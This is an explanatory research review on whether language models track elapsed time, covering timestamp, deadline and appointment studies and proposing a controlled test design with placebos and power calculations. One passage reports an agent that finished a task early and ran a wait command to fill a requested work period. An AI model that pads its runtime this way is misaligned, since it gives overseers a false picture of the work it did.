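| Timestamps that contradict length | 47.7 | 26.8 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 16.3 | 12.9 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 94.3 | 99.1 |

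In the last two versions, the longer reply took less time according to the timestamps, which determined the correct answer. Since there were only two possible answers, a score well below 50% means the model mostly followed length. With token counts in the prompt, the two small models followed length more than 80% of the time, and the two large ordinary models were divided between the cues. The reasoning models almost always followed the timestamps. DeepSeek made R1-Distill by training Llama 3.3 70B further on written reasoning, so the gap between R1-Distill's score of 94.3% and Llama's 40.1% suggests the reasoning made the difference.

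The researchers also had each model explain its answers. In the last version, Llama 3.3 70B referred to the timestamps in 93% of its explanations, but only 43% of those answers were correct. So a model can mention a timestamp in its explanation and still give an answer that contradicts it.

This experiment is good evidence that models associate longer text with more time, but weaker evidence that they perceive time passing. Other models had already written the replies, and in the first three versions the prompt said that both came from the same model at a constant speed. A person could answer correctly just by knowing that longer texts take longer to write. With timestamps, the model only has to subtract one time from another.

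### Urgent wording

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions from three benchmarks. Replies became shorter in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The average reduction was 10.6% on OpenbookQA (elementary science questions), 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on the much harder GPQA. Qwen2.5 72B shortened its OpenbookQA replies the most, by 20.7%.

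Accuracy stayed within a percentage point on the two easier tests. On GPQA it rose for all six models, including by 4.1 points for R1-Distill, 3.9 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2.9 for QwQ. The researchers suggest that urgency may discourage unnecessary reasoning that leads to mistakes. This is possible, but a four-point gain is only about eight of GPQA's 198 questions, and irrelevant dates changed scores on the same test by similar amounts. Comparing the urgent prompts with a placebo of the same length, such as "I'm in a big library right now", would show how much of the change came from urgency.

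Wang and colleagues call the shorter replies "temporal empathy", but they also offer a simpler explanation. Words like "quick" and "brief" occur in similar contexts, so a model asked for a quick answer may write a brief one without estimating how long the reply will take. Most of the urgent sentences asked for a quick answer, as in "Please give me the answer quickly!!!", so one would expect a learned association to produce shorter replies. Shorter replies are still useful, since a person in a hurry also has less time to read.

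### BombRush

The third experiment was a game called BombRush, in which a model had to find a hidden bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it exploded. At each step the model received a map, the direction and distance of the bomb, and the number of seconds left. It then wrote its reasoning and moved one square. The game subtracted time for every token the model wrote, so longer reasoning left less time to find the bomb.

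The researchers compared this game with two variants. In one, there was a treasure instead of a bomb and no time limit. In the other, harder one, the bomb moved and the model had to give up a move to detect it. Each of four models played each variant 100 times.

| Model | Success: treasure | Success: bomb | Success: moving bomb | Tokens per step: treasure | Tokens per step: bomb | Tokens per step: moving bomb |
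|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 89% | 73% | 238 | 287 | 260 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 85% | 66% | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 67% | 78% | 74% | 580 | 673 | 660 |
| QwQ 32B | 97% | 96% | 90% | 2,472 | 2,624 | 2,646 |

All four models wrote more per step with a bomb than with a treasure, even though writing less would have saved time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the bomb task being harder and point instead to how output changed during each game. Llama and QwQ wrote less per step as the bomb's countdown fell, but their output stayed steady in the treasure hunt. Qwen's output hardly changed. R1-Distill wrote less after the first step in every variant, including the one without a clock, although the drop was larger with a bomb.

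Llama had little reason to hurry in the game with the stationary bomb, which allowed 300 seconds and at most 20 steps:

```
time per step       = 287 tokens × 0.042 seconds   ≈ 12 seconds
time for 20 steps   = 20 × 12                      ≈ 240 seconds
```

At its average pace, Llama would have reached the step limit with a minute left, and it never ran out of time in 100 games. If it had compared its pace with the countdown, it could have kept writing at the same length. Instead, it wrote less as the remaining time fell, which looks more like an association between countdowns and haste than a calculation of how much time it needed.

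The reasoning models provide better evidence of inference. In the moving-bomb variant, 51% of QwQ's outputs and 44% of R1-Distill's mentioned that writing less would save time, compared with 9% of Llama's and none of Qwen's. Time also mattered more in this variant, where 10% to 30% of games ended because the clock ran out. But every model was given the seconds left at each step, so these remarks show that the models could use a stated time, not that they sensed time passing.

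### Estimates of a model's own running time

If models could convert tokens into time, they should be able to estimate how long their own replies take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested this on 68 tasks by asking the model before each one how many seconds it would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, usually underestimated, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real times.

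The models' estimates were still wrong when they were asked for after the tasks, with the finished replies in context. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. Converting a reply's length into seconds requires the model's generation speed, which depends on the hardware and isn't in the prompt. GPT-5's estimates before the tasks correlated moderately with the real times (0.55), so they gave some indication of which tasks would take longer, but not of how long they would take.

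Garikaparthi also reports that GPT-5 chose the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder was faster. This result is less convincing. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time, but if all four tested models guessed, the chance that at least one would do that badly is about 12%.

Newer models with access to a clock can do much better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. It removed information about time from the record of a run, then asked each agent how long the run had taken. The typical error grew fivefold for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1, so the agents' better estimates had depended heavily on times written in the record.

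### The same weather question after two minutes and two days

Suppose a user asks an agent at 9:00 on June 24 whether it will rain in Oslo that afternoon. The agent looks up the forecast and replies that it will stay dry. The user then asks, "Do I need an umbrella this afternoon?" In one version of the prompt, this second message is timestamped 9:02 on the same day, and in the other, 9:00 on June 26. The two versions are otherwise identical.

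Two minutes after looking up the weather, the agent should answer from the forecast it already has. After two days, "this afternoon" refers to a different day, so the agent should look up the weather again. A tester can also ask for the radius of the Earth, which doesn't change, to check whether the agent understands when an answer goes out of date or just repeats a lookup after any long gap.

| Explanation | Weather after two minutes | Weather after two days | Earth's radius after two days |
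|---|---|---|---|
| Token effect | Either response | Either response | Either response |
| Association of timestamps with live data | New lookup | New lookup | New lookup |
| Association of long gaps with checking again | Earlier forecast | New lookup | New lookup |
| Temporal inference | Earlier forecast | New lookup | Earlier result |

If the difference comes from a token effect, changing 9:02 to 9:04 could affect the response as much as adding two days. If it comes from inference, the response should also depend on what the user wants. For example, if the user asks on June 26 what forecast the agent gave on June 24, the agent should answer from the conversation, even though the forecast is two days old.

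Elapsed time provides a clearer test than mood or length because it affects which action is correct. If a model writes 5% less when the prompt says December, neither version is wrong, and many causes could explain the difference. An agent should check this afternoon's forecast again if its last lookup was two days ago, but repeating the lookup after two minutes usually wastes time. Random variation will sometimes produce the right action, but it won't consistently produce a new lookup after two days and none after two minutes.

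### Timestamps on an agent's messages

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, ran a large test of this kind, called TicToc. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock prices to university rules. Each conversation has three versions with different gaps before the last message. The gaps average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for fast-changing information, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for slow-changing information.

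At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool or answer directly in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which the judges clearly favored one response. Many cases were unclear because the right response is obvious only when the gap is very short or very long for the information in question.

They tested 18 models with and without a timestamp in front of every message. Their score averages two percentages, the share of cases needing a lookup in which the model tried one and the share not needing one in which it answered directly. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, and with them no model exceeded 65%. The score also gives the difference between a model's lookup rates in the two kinds of case:

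```
difference in lookup rates   = 2 × score − 100%
best score without timestamps: 2 × 55% − 100%     ≈ 10 points
upper limit with timestamps:   2 × 65% − 100%     = 30 points
```

With timestamps, even the best model looked things up at most 30 percentage points more often when people wanted it to than when they didn't. Some OpenAI models and larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, so the stated time gap had a weak effect.

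For most models, timestamps increased lookups in both kinds of case. This suggests that the mere presence of timestamps made models more likely to use a tool, perhaps because timestamps often appear next to live data in training text. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a placebo string, such as a message number in the same place, so the effect of adding any string there could also explain part of the increase.

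Stating the time gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", left most models' scores unchanged and raised a few by at most 4 points, so difficulty with subtraction doesn't seem to be the main problem. The models usually answered without considering the gap. Qwen3 models' written reasoning included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and any word about time in only 9% to 16%.

Models also made more lookups in conversations with more turns, even when elapsed times were similar, so they may have treated the number of turns as a sign that information was old. That resembles the token-time hypothesis, but here the number of turns was misleading, since the same number can take three minutes or three days.

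Adding "Be aware of the time elapsed" to the system prompt had little or no effect. Detailed examples of when to look things up helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Further training on people's preferences greatly improved all five small models tested, even in settings absent from the training. The models could therefore learn to use the timestamps, but ordinary training had not taught them to do so reliably.

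*ChronoState* (2026) describes a way to feed elapsed time to the model as a number through a hidden channel instead of writing it in the prompt. This would avoid the effects of a particular date string, but the model would still need to learn what the number implies for its next action.

### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different consequence of elapsed time. A user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6, and the conversation includes notes on how to prepare. The user later asks how to plan the evening. If it is the day before the check-up, the agent should help with the preparation. If it is a month after the check-up, the agent should recognize that the date has passed and that it doesn't know whether the user went.

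The prompt contained no current date, but the agent could call a clock. Four of the five models called it in 105 of 112 conversations after the appointment. Yet these models still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of the 92 replies that the researchers could label clearly.

Across three versions of the test, the models wrote in their reasoning that the date had passed in 342 of 346 cases. In 116 of those, they didn't use this in their advice and still told the user to prepare. One reason may be that the saved notes included a plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow, which looks like an answer to a question about tonight, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated this plan a month late.

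The next table shows how the number of outdated replies changed when the researchers supplied the date in other ways. The middle column shows the number for the same cases when only the clock was available.

| Information added to the prompt | Outdated replies with only the clock | Outdated replies with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
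| Result of a clock call | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Statement that the appointment date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The models had nearly always reached the conclusion in the last row on their own, but their advice changed every time only when the prompt stated it. Stating it may signal that the passed date matters to the answer. Even then, 54% of the replies used wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the conversation stated that the user had attended. That figure is approximate because the word search also counted hedged remarks.

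When the prompt already contained the result of a clock call, the number of outdated replies rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day gap to 30 of 93 after a 120-day gap. A model that acted on the comparison of dates would do equally well after either gap.

Not every model fails this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned that the date had passed but still gave outdated advice in 58 of 87 cases, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did this in none of 84. All the conversations were in Chinese and followed a similar pattern, so the results may not apply to every kind of plan.

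### Deadlines with and without a countdown

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The agents learned the limit only at the start in one condition, and also received the time left at every turn in the other. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this rule.

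Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when the time limit was stated once and in 97 of 300 with the countdown. Their opening offers were equally good either way, but they were much more likely to accept an offer with the countdown. Without the speech delay, the difference at a 30-second limit was even larger, with deals in 1% of negotiations when the limit was stated once and 84% with the countdown.

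The agents could negotiate quickly when the limit was a number of messages. With only five messages, they reached a deal 99% of the time. In the timed negotiations without a countdown, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average:

```
average time limit            = (240 + 300 + 360) / 3   = 300 seconds
time per message              = 300 / 6.7               ≈ 45 seconds
time needed for 5 messages    = 5 × 45                  ≈ 225 seconds
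```

Even the shortest limit therefore left room for about five messages. The agents had the number of seconds each word took, which is the information needed to convert message length into time. Their failure to reach deals is evidence that models don't reliably make this conversion on their own, even when the rate is available.

However, deals were more common when each message began with "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" instead of a countdown. This reminder was the same at every turn, including the first, so it gave no information about elapsed time. A higher rate of deals can therefore come from associating urgent words with conceding. To detect temporal inference, a test would also need cases with plenty of time left, in which the agent gets a worse deal by accepting too early.

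In May 2026, the researchers tried two other instructions. Repeating the original limit at every turn raised the share of deals from 2.3% to 6.7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 40.0% to 47.3% for GPT-4.1, far less than the countdown did, and didn't help GPT-5-mini. Telling agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move had mixed results:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
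|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Told to estimate the time | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest may have estimated the time from the length of the conversation, as the token-time hypothesis predicts. The instruction also made it write about the deadline at every turn, which could have had a similar effect to the urgent reminder. Comparing its estimates with the real clock would help distinguish between these explanations.

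The effect of a countdown also differs between models. Sehgal and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in five of ten model configurations. Some of the others almost never reached a deal, which made an effect hard to detect. But Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed about 31% of negotiations whether or not it was told how much time was left.

Agents that can check a clock sometimes follow time instructions closely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long.

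Fable mostly stopped when it had finished the task, which is sensible for many requests but not when it has been explicitly told to keep working. Astra was accurate but didn't always use the time well. In 14 of the 158 runs the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

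## How to test whether the time itself matters

Several of the tests so far lacked a control, so their results have more than one possible explanation. Kelvin Law's puzzles and the timestamped messages in TicToc, for example, had no placebo string. The design below adds the missing controls and is small enough for one person to run.

The test uses the hour as its example because one added fact can cancel what an hour usually implies. The tester sends a model a short request, such as "I want to delete our old customer database. Should I do it now?", with a sentence that states a time, and records whether the reply recommends waiting. The main measure, the night effect, is the share of replies that recommend waiting when the stated time is at night, minus the share when it is the matching time in the afternoon.

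The test needs about 40 requests for which the hour matters, such as phoning a customer or starting a noisy repair, and about 40 for which it doesn't, such as a multiplication. The second group is scored on whether the answers are correct. Simple requests are best, because if a task needs many skills, a changed answer could come from a failure in any of them. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) describes a test called *WhatCounts* that uses very simple tasks for this reason.

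### The conditions

The tester picks 16 clock times between 1:00 and 5:00 and uses each with both AM and PM, which makes 32 times in 16 pairs.

| Condition | Example of the added text | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| No time | None | 32, all identical |
| Serial number | "It is unit 310 A." | 32 |
| Location | "I'm writing from Leeds." | 32 |
| Time in four formats | "It is 3:10 AM", "It is 03:10", "It is ten past three in the morning", "Local time: 0310 hours" | 128 |
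| Time moved by two minutes | "It is 3:12 AM." | 32 |
| Time from a log file | "The log says the last backup finished at 3:10 AM." | 32 |
| Time from a story | "In the novel I'm reading, it is 3:10 AM." | 32 |
| Usual meaning canceled | "It is 3:10 AM. My team's shift has just started and everyone is here." | 32 |
| Time contradicted | "It is 3:10 AM. The sun is shining and my team is just back from lunch." | 32 |

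That is 384 prompts for each request and 30,720 for all 80.

Serial numbers and locations can serve as placebo strings. The serial numbers "310 A" and "310 P" take the place of AM and PM. For locations, the tester randomly divides 32 towns into two groups. The towns should be in one time zone, because a model could otherwise infer different hours from them. Even a greeting may not be a neutral placebo. *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024) describes research by Abel Salinas, who suggests that a model may associate "hello" with forums where people often start that way, and so with the kind of answers found there. Using two unrelated kinds of placebo reduces this risk.

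The added texts should also be similar in length. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) pads prompts to a fixed number of characters, then logs their token counts, which can still differ.

Changing AM to PM moves the stated time by twelve hours. Moving it by two minutes changes about as many tokens, one or two, but hardly changes the meaning. If both edits affect replies equally, the meaning of the time is probably not causing the effect.

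In the last two conditions, the extra facts appear with both AM and PM. This matters because words such as "lunch" have associations of their own. If the time and the extra fact each simply push the reply in some direction, their effects add up, and the effect of the fact cancels out of the comparison:

```
share that recommends waiting   = a(time) + b(fact)
night effect without the fact   = a(AM) − a(PM)
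night effect with the fact      = [a(AM) + b] − [a(PM) + b] = a(AM) − a(PM)
```

The night effect should therefore shrink if the model infers something from the hour, because the fact changes what the hour implies, but it will stay the same if the model merely associates the hour with waiting. The calculation fails when nearly all or nearly none of the replies recommend waiting, because the share then can't rise or fall freely. A short pilot can identify such requests, which the tester should replace.

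The same conditions work for dates. The dates 2026-01-01 and 2026-07-01 are half a year apart but differ by only one digit. For the reverse case, 31 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 are one day apart but have few characters in common. To cancel the usual meaning of December, the prompt could say that the user's office closes in July instead. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) changes only the date, giving the same Wikipedia pages different retrieval dates. It then repeats the test with two rewordings of the text that explains what the dates mean.

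### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Token effect | Learned association | Temporal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night time against no time | Change in any direction | More advice to wait | More advice to wait |
| Two groups of serial numbers or towns | Differences as large as between AM and PM | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| AM against PM in four formats | Size and direction vary with the format | Same direction, weaker in rare formats | About the same in every format |
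| Two minutes' difference | As much change as twelve hours | Almost none | Almost none, unless a deadline falls in between |
| Time from a log file or a story | Unpredictable | Night effect remains | No night effect |
| Team's shift has just started | Unpredictable | Night effect remains | Night effect mostly disappears |
| Time contradicted | Unpredictable | Night effect remains | Night effect shrinks, or the reply asks about the time |
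| Requests unrelated to the hour | Occasional changes in any direction | Remarks about the hour, same answer | No change |

The tests with serial numbers, towns, formats and two-minute shifts can only rule out a token effect. A model that passes all of them may still be relying on an association. The tester needs the tests with the log file, the story, the new shift and the contradiction to separate association from inference.

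Comparing prompts that state a time with prompts that don't is the weakest comparison, because association and inference predict the same result and adding any sentence can change the style of a reply, as it seems to have done in Law's test. It still helps show whether the night time, the afternoon time or both changed the replies.

A model's response to the time may have more than one explanation. If the night effect is 30 percentage points in the plain condition and 12 when the prompt adds that the shift has just started, the added fact removed 60% of the effect. Reporting that percentage is more informative than concluding that the model does or doesn't reason about time.

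When other facts in the prompt contradict the stated time, the tester needs to predict which evidence the model should follow. Daylight and a recent lunch are two independent signs that 3:10 AM is wrong, so a good reply would question the time or assume it is afternoon. The tester could also vary the number of contradicting facts from zero to three. If the model is inferring the user's situation from the prompt, the night effect should shrink with each added fact. Wang and colleagues similarly added token counts that conflicted with the timestamps, and ran each version 20 times.

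### How much irrelevant changes can matter

The placebos are necessary because a model's results can vary with prompt changes that leave the task the same, an effect called prompt sensitivity. In the study that Cohen describes, adding a space at the start or end of a prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 predictions, or about 5%. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, put solved examples in front of multiple-choice questions and varied only the character between the examples. MMLU scores with the best and worst of 30 characters differed by 18 points for a Llama model, 24 for a Qwen model and 29 for a Gemma model.

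For GPT-4o the gap was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". This gap is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change, because the question mark was an outlier. The average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounted for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 5.7 points.

Some reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 versions of the instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge by the probability of each answer option, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the versions. This fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one. Their human reviewers largely agreed with the judge. A scoring method that depends on the exact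 form of an answer can make a change of style look like a loss of ability.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also found little sensitivity to wording on MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the score. But that 1.4-point range is nearly three times as large as a half-point effect of the month, so the sensitivity is not low for a test looking for an effect that small.

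*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring, attributing up to half of the variation in a model's results to changes that preserve meaning. Among the current commercial models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points under the worst typing or spacing changes but only 0.4 under paraphrasing. The researchers ran each prompt once, so they note that random variation between runs may account for part of the total variation.

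These studies changed different things and scored them differently, so none gives a noise figure that a tester can apply to another model or task. The placebos in the design measure the noise directly.

### Predictions and paired comparisons

The tester should write down the predictions, including the direction of each effect, before collecting any replies. A prediction such as "December scores are lower than May scores" is specific enough to be proved wrong, while a rise or a fall in any month would fit "the month changes the score".

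A tester may still run exploratory tests first, as long as the final test uses new material. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. He ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of behavior, picked the two that had changed most clearly, and wrote new questions for them. He reports only the results from the new questions, since the two behaviors might have stood out in the preliminary test by chance.

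Each request should appear in every condition, so that the tester can compare replies to the same request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because some questions are harder than others, and a paired comparison removes that variation. The gain is large when only the date changes. Suppose that a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and that a new date changes 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, the median that Zahran and colleagues found:

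```
standard error, different questions   = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000)   ≈ 1.8 points
standard error, same questions        = √(0.066 / 1,000)           ≈ 0.8 points
```

An unpaired test would need almost five times as many questions for the same precision.

Related questions don't count as separate evidence. Kaplan wrote each question in six wordings and treated the six as one unit, because a model will probably answer all six similarly. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error three times too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and groups.

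For the 40 requests in which the hour matters, the precision of one condition is easy to estimate. A yes-or-no measure varies most when half of the replies recommend waiting:

```
standard error for one pair of times   = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 40)   ≈ 11.2 points
standard error for 16 pairs            = 11.2 / √16               ≈ 2.8 points
night effect detectable at 80% power   = 2.8 × 2.8                ≈ 8 points
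```

The second 2.8 in the last line is the number of standard errors required for 80% power at the 5% significance level. A difference between the night effects of two conditions must be about 11 points to be detected with that power. The test is therefore sensitive enough for advice, where a real effect should be large. These figures apply only to the 40 requests in the test. A claim about requests in general must also account for how much the hour's effect varies from one request to another.

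### Date strings as a random sample

Effects on benchmark scores are much smaller, and the main problem in measuring them is the choice of date strings. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, the mistake of testing a few words and drawing conclusions about a whole category. One experimenter may pick some nouns and verbs and find that people spell the nouns better, while another may pick different words and find the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant even if nouns and verbs are equally easy to spell, because recruiting more people doesn't add more words.

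*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) found the same problem with GPT-4. When asked how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 20 words, the model was right 48% of the time. Rewording the question raised this to 76%, and replacing "mango" and "peach" in the list with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 30%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so random variation in the replies can't explain the differences, and a single figure for how well GPT-4 counts would have been misleading.

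A test of December against May has the same weakness if it uses one date for each month. Suppose that changing the date within a month shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Each month's score then includes an error of that size from its date string:

```
standard error of the difference   = √(0.5² + 0.5²)   ≈ 0.71 points
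```

Drawing more completions from the same two prompts doesn't reduce this figure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes repeatability, which you test by running the same prompt again, from robustness, which you test by changing the wording.

More completions can even make a false conclusion more likely. Suppose the month has no effect and the tester draws enough completions to reduce the sampling error of the difference to 0.1 points. A tester who ignores the variation between date strings would call any difference above 0.2 points significant. With an error of 0.71 points from the strings, a difference that large would occur about 78% of the time. Lynch's comparison of May and December used one date string for each month, so it was open to this problem.

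The solution is to use several randomly chosen dates from each month. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs, and it works equally well for dates. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points among dates and a true difference of 0.5 points between months,

```
dates per month   = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5² + 0.5²) / 0.5²   ≈ 15.7
```

| Dates per month | Standard error of the difference | Power to detect 0.5 points |
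|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 81% |

These figures assume that the tester knows the standard deviation. A t-test, which estimates it from the data, needs 17 dates. A tester who uses only one date per month cannot estimate the standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points would take 63 dates per month, so the tester would need dates from at least three years.

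Sampling noise comes on top of this. Suppose that it adds a standard deviation of 0.7 points to each run through the questions. The tester can then repeat each date several times or spend the same effort on new dates:

| Runs per date | Dates needed per month | Total runs for both months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 94 |
| 4 | 24 | 192 |
| 16 | 18 | 576 |

New dates are the better choice because they average out both kinds of noise. Messing found something similar on MMLU, where asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from spreading the same number of requests across more questions and wordings.

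His statistical model helps show what each kind of extra data can do. In a simplified form adapted to dates, it is

score = average + month + question + date string + question × date string + random variation.

The fifth term covers cases where a particular date changes the answer to a particular question. Sampling more completions reduces only the random variation. Adding more questions also reduces the fifth term, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a date string that raises or lowers scores on all questions. Only adding more date strings reduces that effect.

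It therefore matters which term the 0.5 points belong to. The date seems mostly to disturb borderline questions independently of each other, so the noise would belong to the fifth term. Four times as many questions would then halve it to 0.25 points, and about four dates per month would be enough in theory. But four dates are too few to estimate the noise well, and it would be risky to assume that measures such as length behave like accuracy.

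Random dates also leave one problem unsolved. All dates in the form "5 December 2025" contain the word "December", so if that word shifts the score for reasons unrelated to its meaning, more December dates won't average out the shift. If the month's name adds its own standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two months has these standard errors:

```
16 dates in one format                = √(2 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.5² / 16)       ≈ 0.46 points
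16 dates spread over four formats     = √(2 × 0.3² / 4 + 2 × 0.5² / 16)   ≈ 0.28 points
```

The tester should write each month in several ways, such as "December", "Dec" and "12". The calculation assumes that the formats have independent effects, which is only roughly true because they share some characters. The tester should also use the same days of the month for May and December, so that the day number doesn't favor either month.

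### Many comparisons and null results

A test with many conditions can produce significant results by chance. If someone compares each of 12 months with the rest at the 5% level, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46%. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. With six planned comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the first is below 0.05/6, the second below 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If every comparison must pass the strictest threshold, the test needs about 25 dates per month instead of 16.

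If a result isn't significant, the tester should report how large an effect the data leave possible, because the time may still have an effect. With 16 dates per month and no sampling noise, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.35 points. That interval would rule out an effect of half a point in either direction, but not one of a quarter of a point.

### Running the test

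The tester should use the same exact version of the model throughout, because a provider can change the model behind a general name such as "latest". Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 through the same API name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

The tester first needs to deal with hidden dates in the prompt. With a downloadable model, the tester can set or remove the date in the chat template and save the complete prompt. None of the evaluation packages and leaderboards that Zahran and colleagues examined recorded the prompt's date as part of their results, though some could save the prompt itself. They also found that the templates of Mistral's and IBM's Granite models add a date only when the user supplies no system prompt. With these models, if the tester leaves the system prompt empty to create the condition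 without a time, that condition would be the only one that contains the real date.

With a hosted model, the tester can ask for the current date in an otherwise empty conversation. A correct answer shows that the provider adds the date to the prompt. The tester can't remove this hidden date, but can run the whole test within one day, away from midnight in both local time and UTC, so that it stays the same, and record the time of each request. If the hidden text also includes the hour, half of the stated times will contradict it, and the test won't isolate the effect of the stated time.

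The tester should send prompts from all conditions in random order. If all the May prompts ran on Monday and all the December prompts on Tuesday, a software change on Monday night could look like an effect of the month. When the order is random, changes in server load or software affect all conditions about equally.

The 32 identical prompts without a time measure the noise floor, or how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one reply per prompt, a tester may mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. Following Kaplan, the tester can also do a null test by randomly dividing the identical prompts into pretend night and afternoon groups and running the whole analysis on them. Over many random divisions, the analysis should give a significant result about 5% of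 the time. If the rate is much higher, the analysis contains a mistake.

The opposite check is to introduce an effect of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, to find the smallest change his test could detect. A simpler version for this design is to take one tenth of the afternoon prompts and add an instruction to recommend waiting. If the analysis doesn't detect the effect of that instruction, its failure to find a night effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

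People or another language model can judge whether a reply recommends waiting. The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences among three AI judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty. Using one judge for all conditions removes most of this uncertainty, because a generally strict judge will be strict about both night and afternoon replies. But a language model that reads "since it's 3 AM" may itself respond to the hour, so the tester should delete times and remarks about them before the judge reads the replies.

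If a model can reason before it answers, the tester should run it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on data that was up to three-quarters harmful, and its answers looked unaffected with reasoning on but had clearly changed with reasoning off. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text hid about half as much of the change as real reasoning did. A time test could include the same control. If the model responds to the new shift as well with meaningless text as with its own reasoning, the improvement isn't evidence that it worked out what the hour implied.

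### What internal methods can add

Researchers who have access to a model's weights can also examine its internal values. A probe for the stated hour, similar to the weighted sums that Gurnee and Tegmark used to predict dates, could show whether "3:10 AM" and "ten past three in the morning" produce similar values, and in which layer. If they do, the model has represented something more general than the characters.

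A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and its success may depend on something that merely accompanies the hour, such as the letters "AM". A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

Changing the internal values gives better evidence of a cause. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a way to change the release year that Llama 2 7B gives for songs, films and books. The method adds a pattern for the target year to the model's internal numbers:

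*x* ← *x* + *α*φ(*z*),

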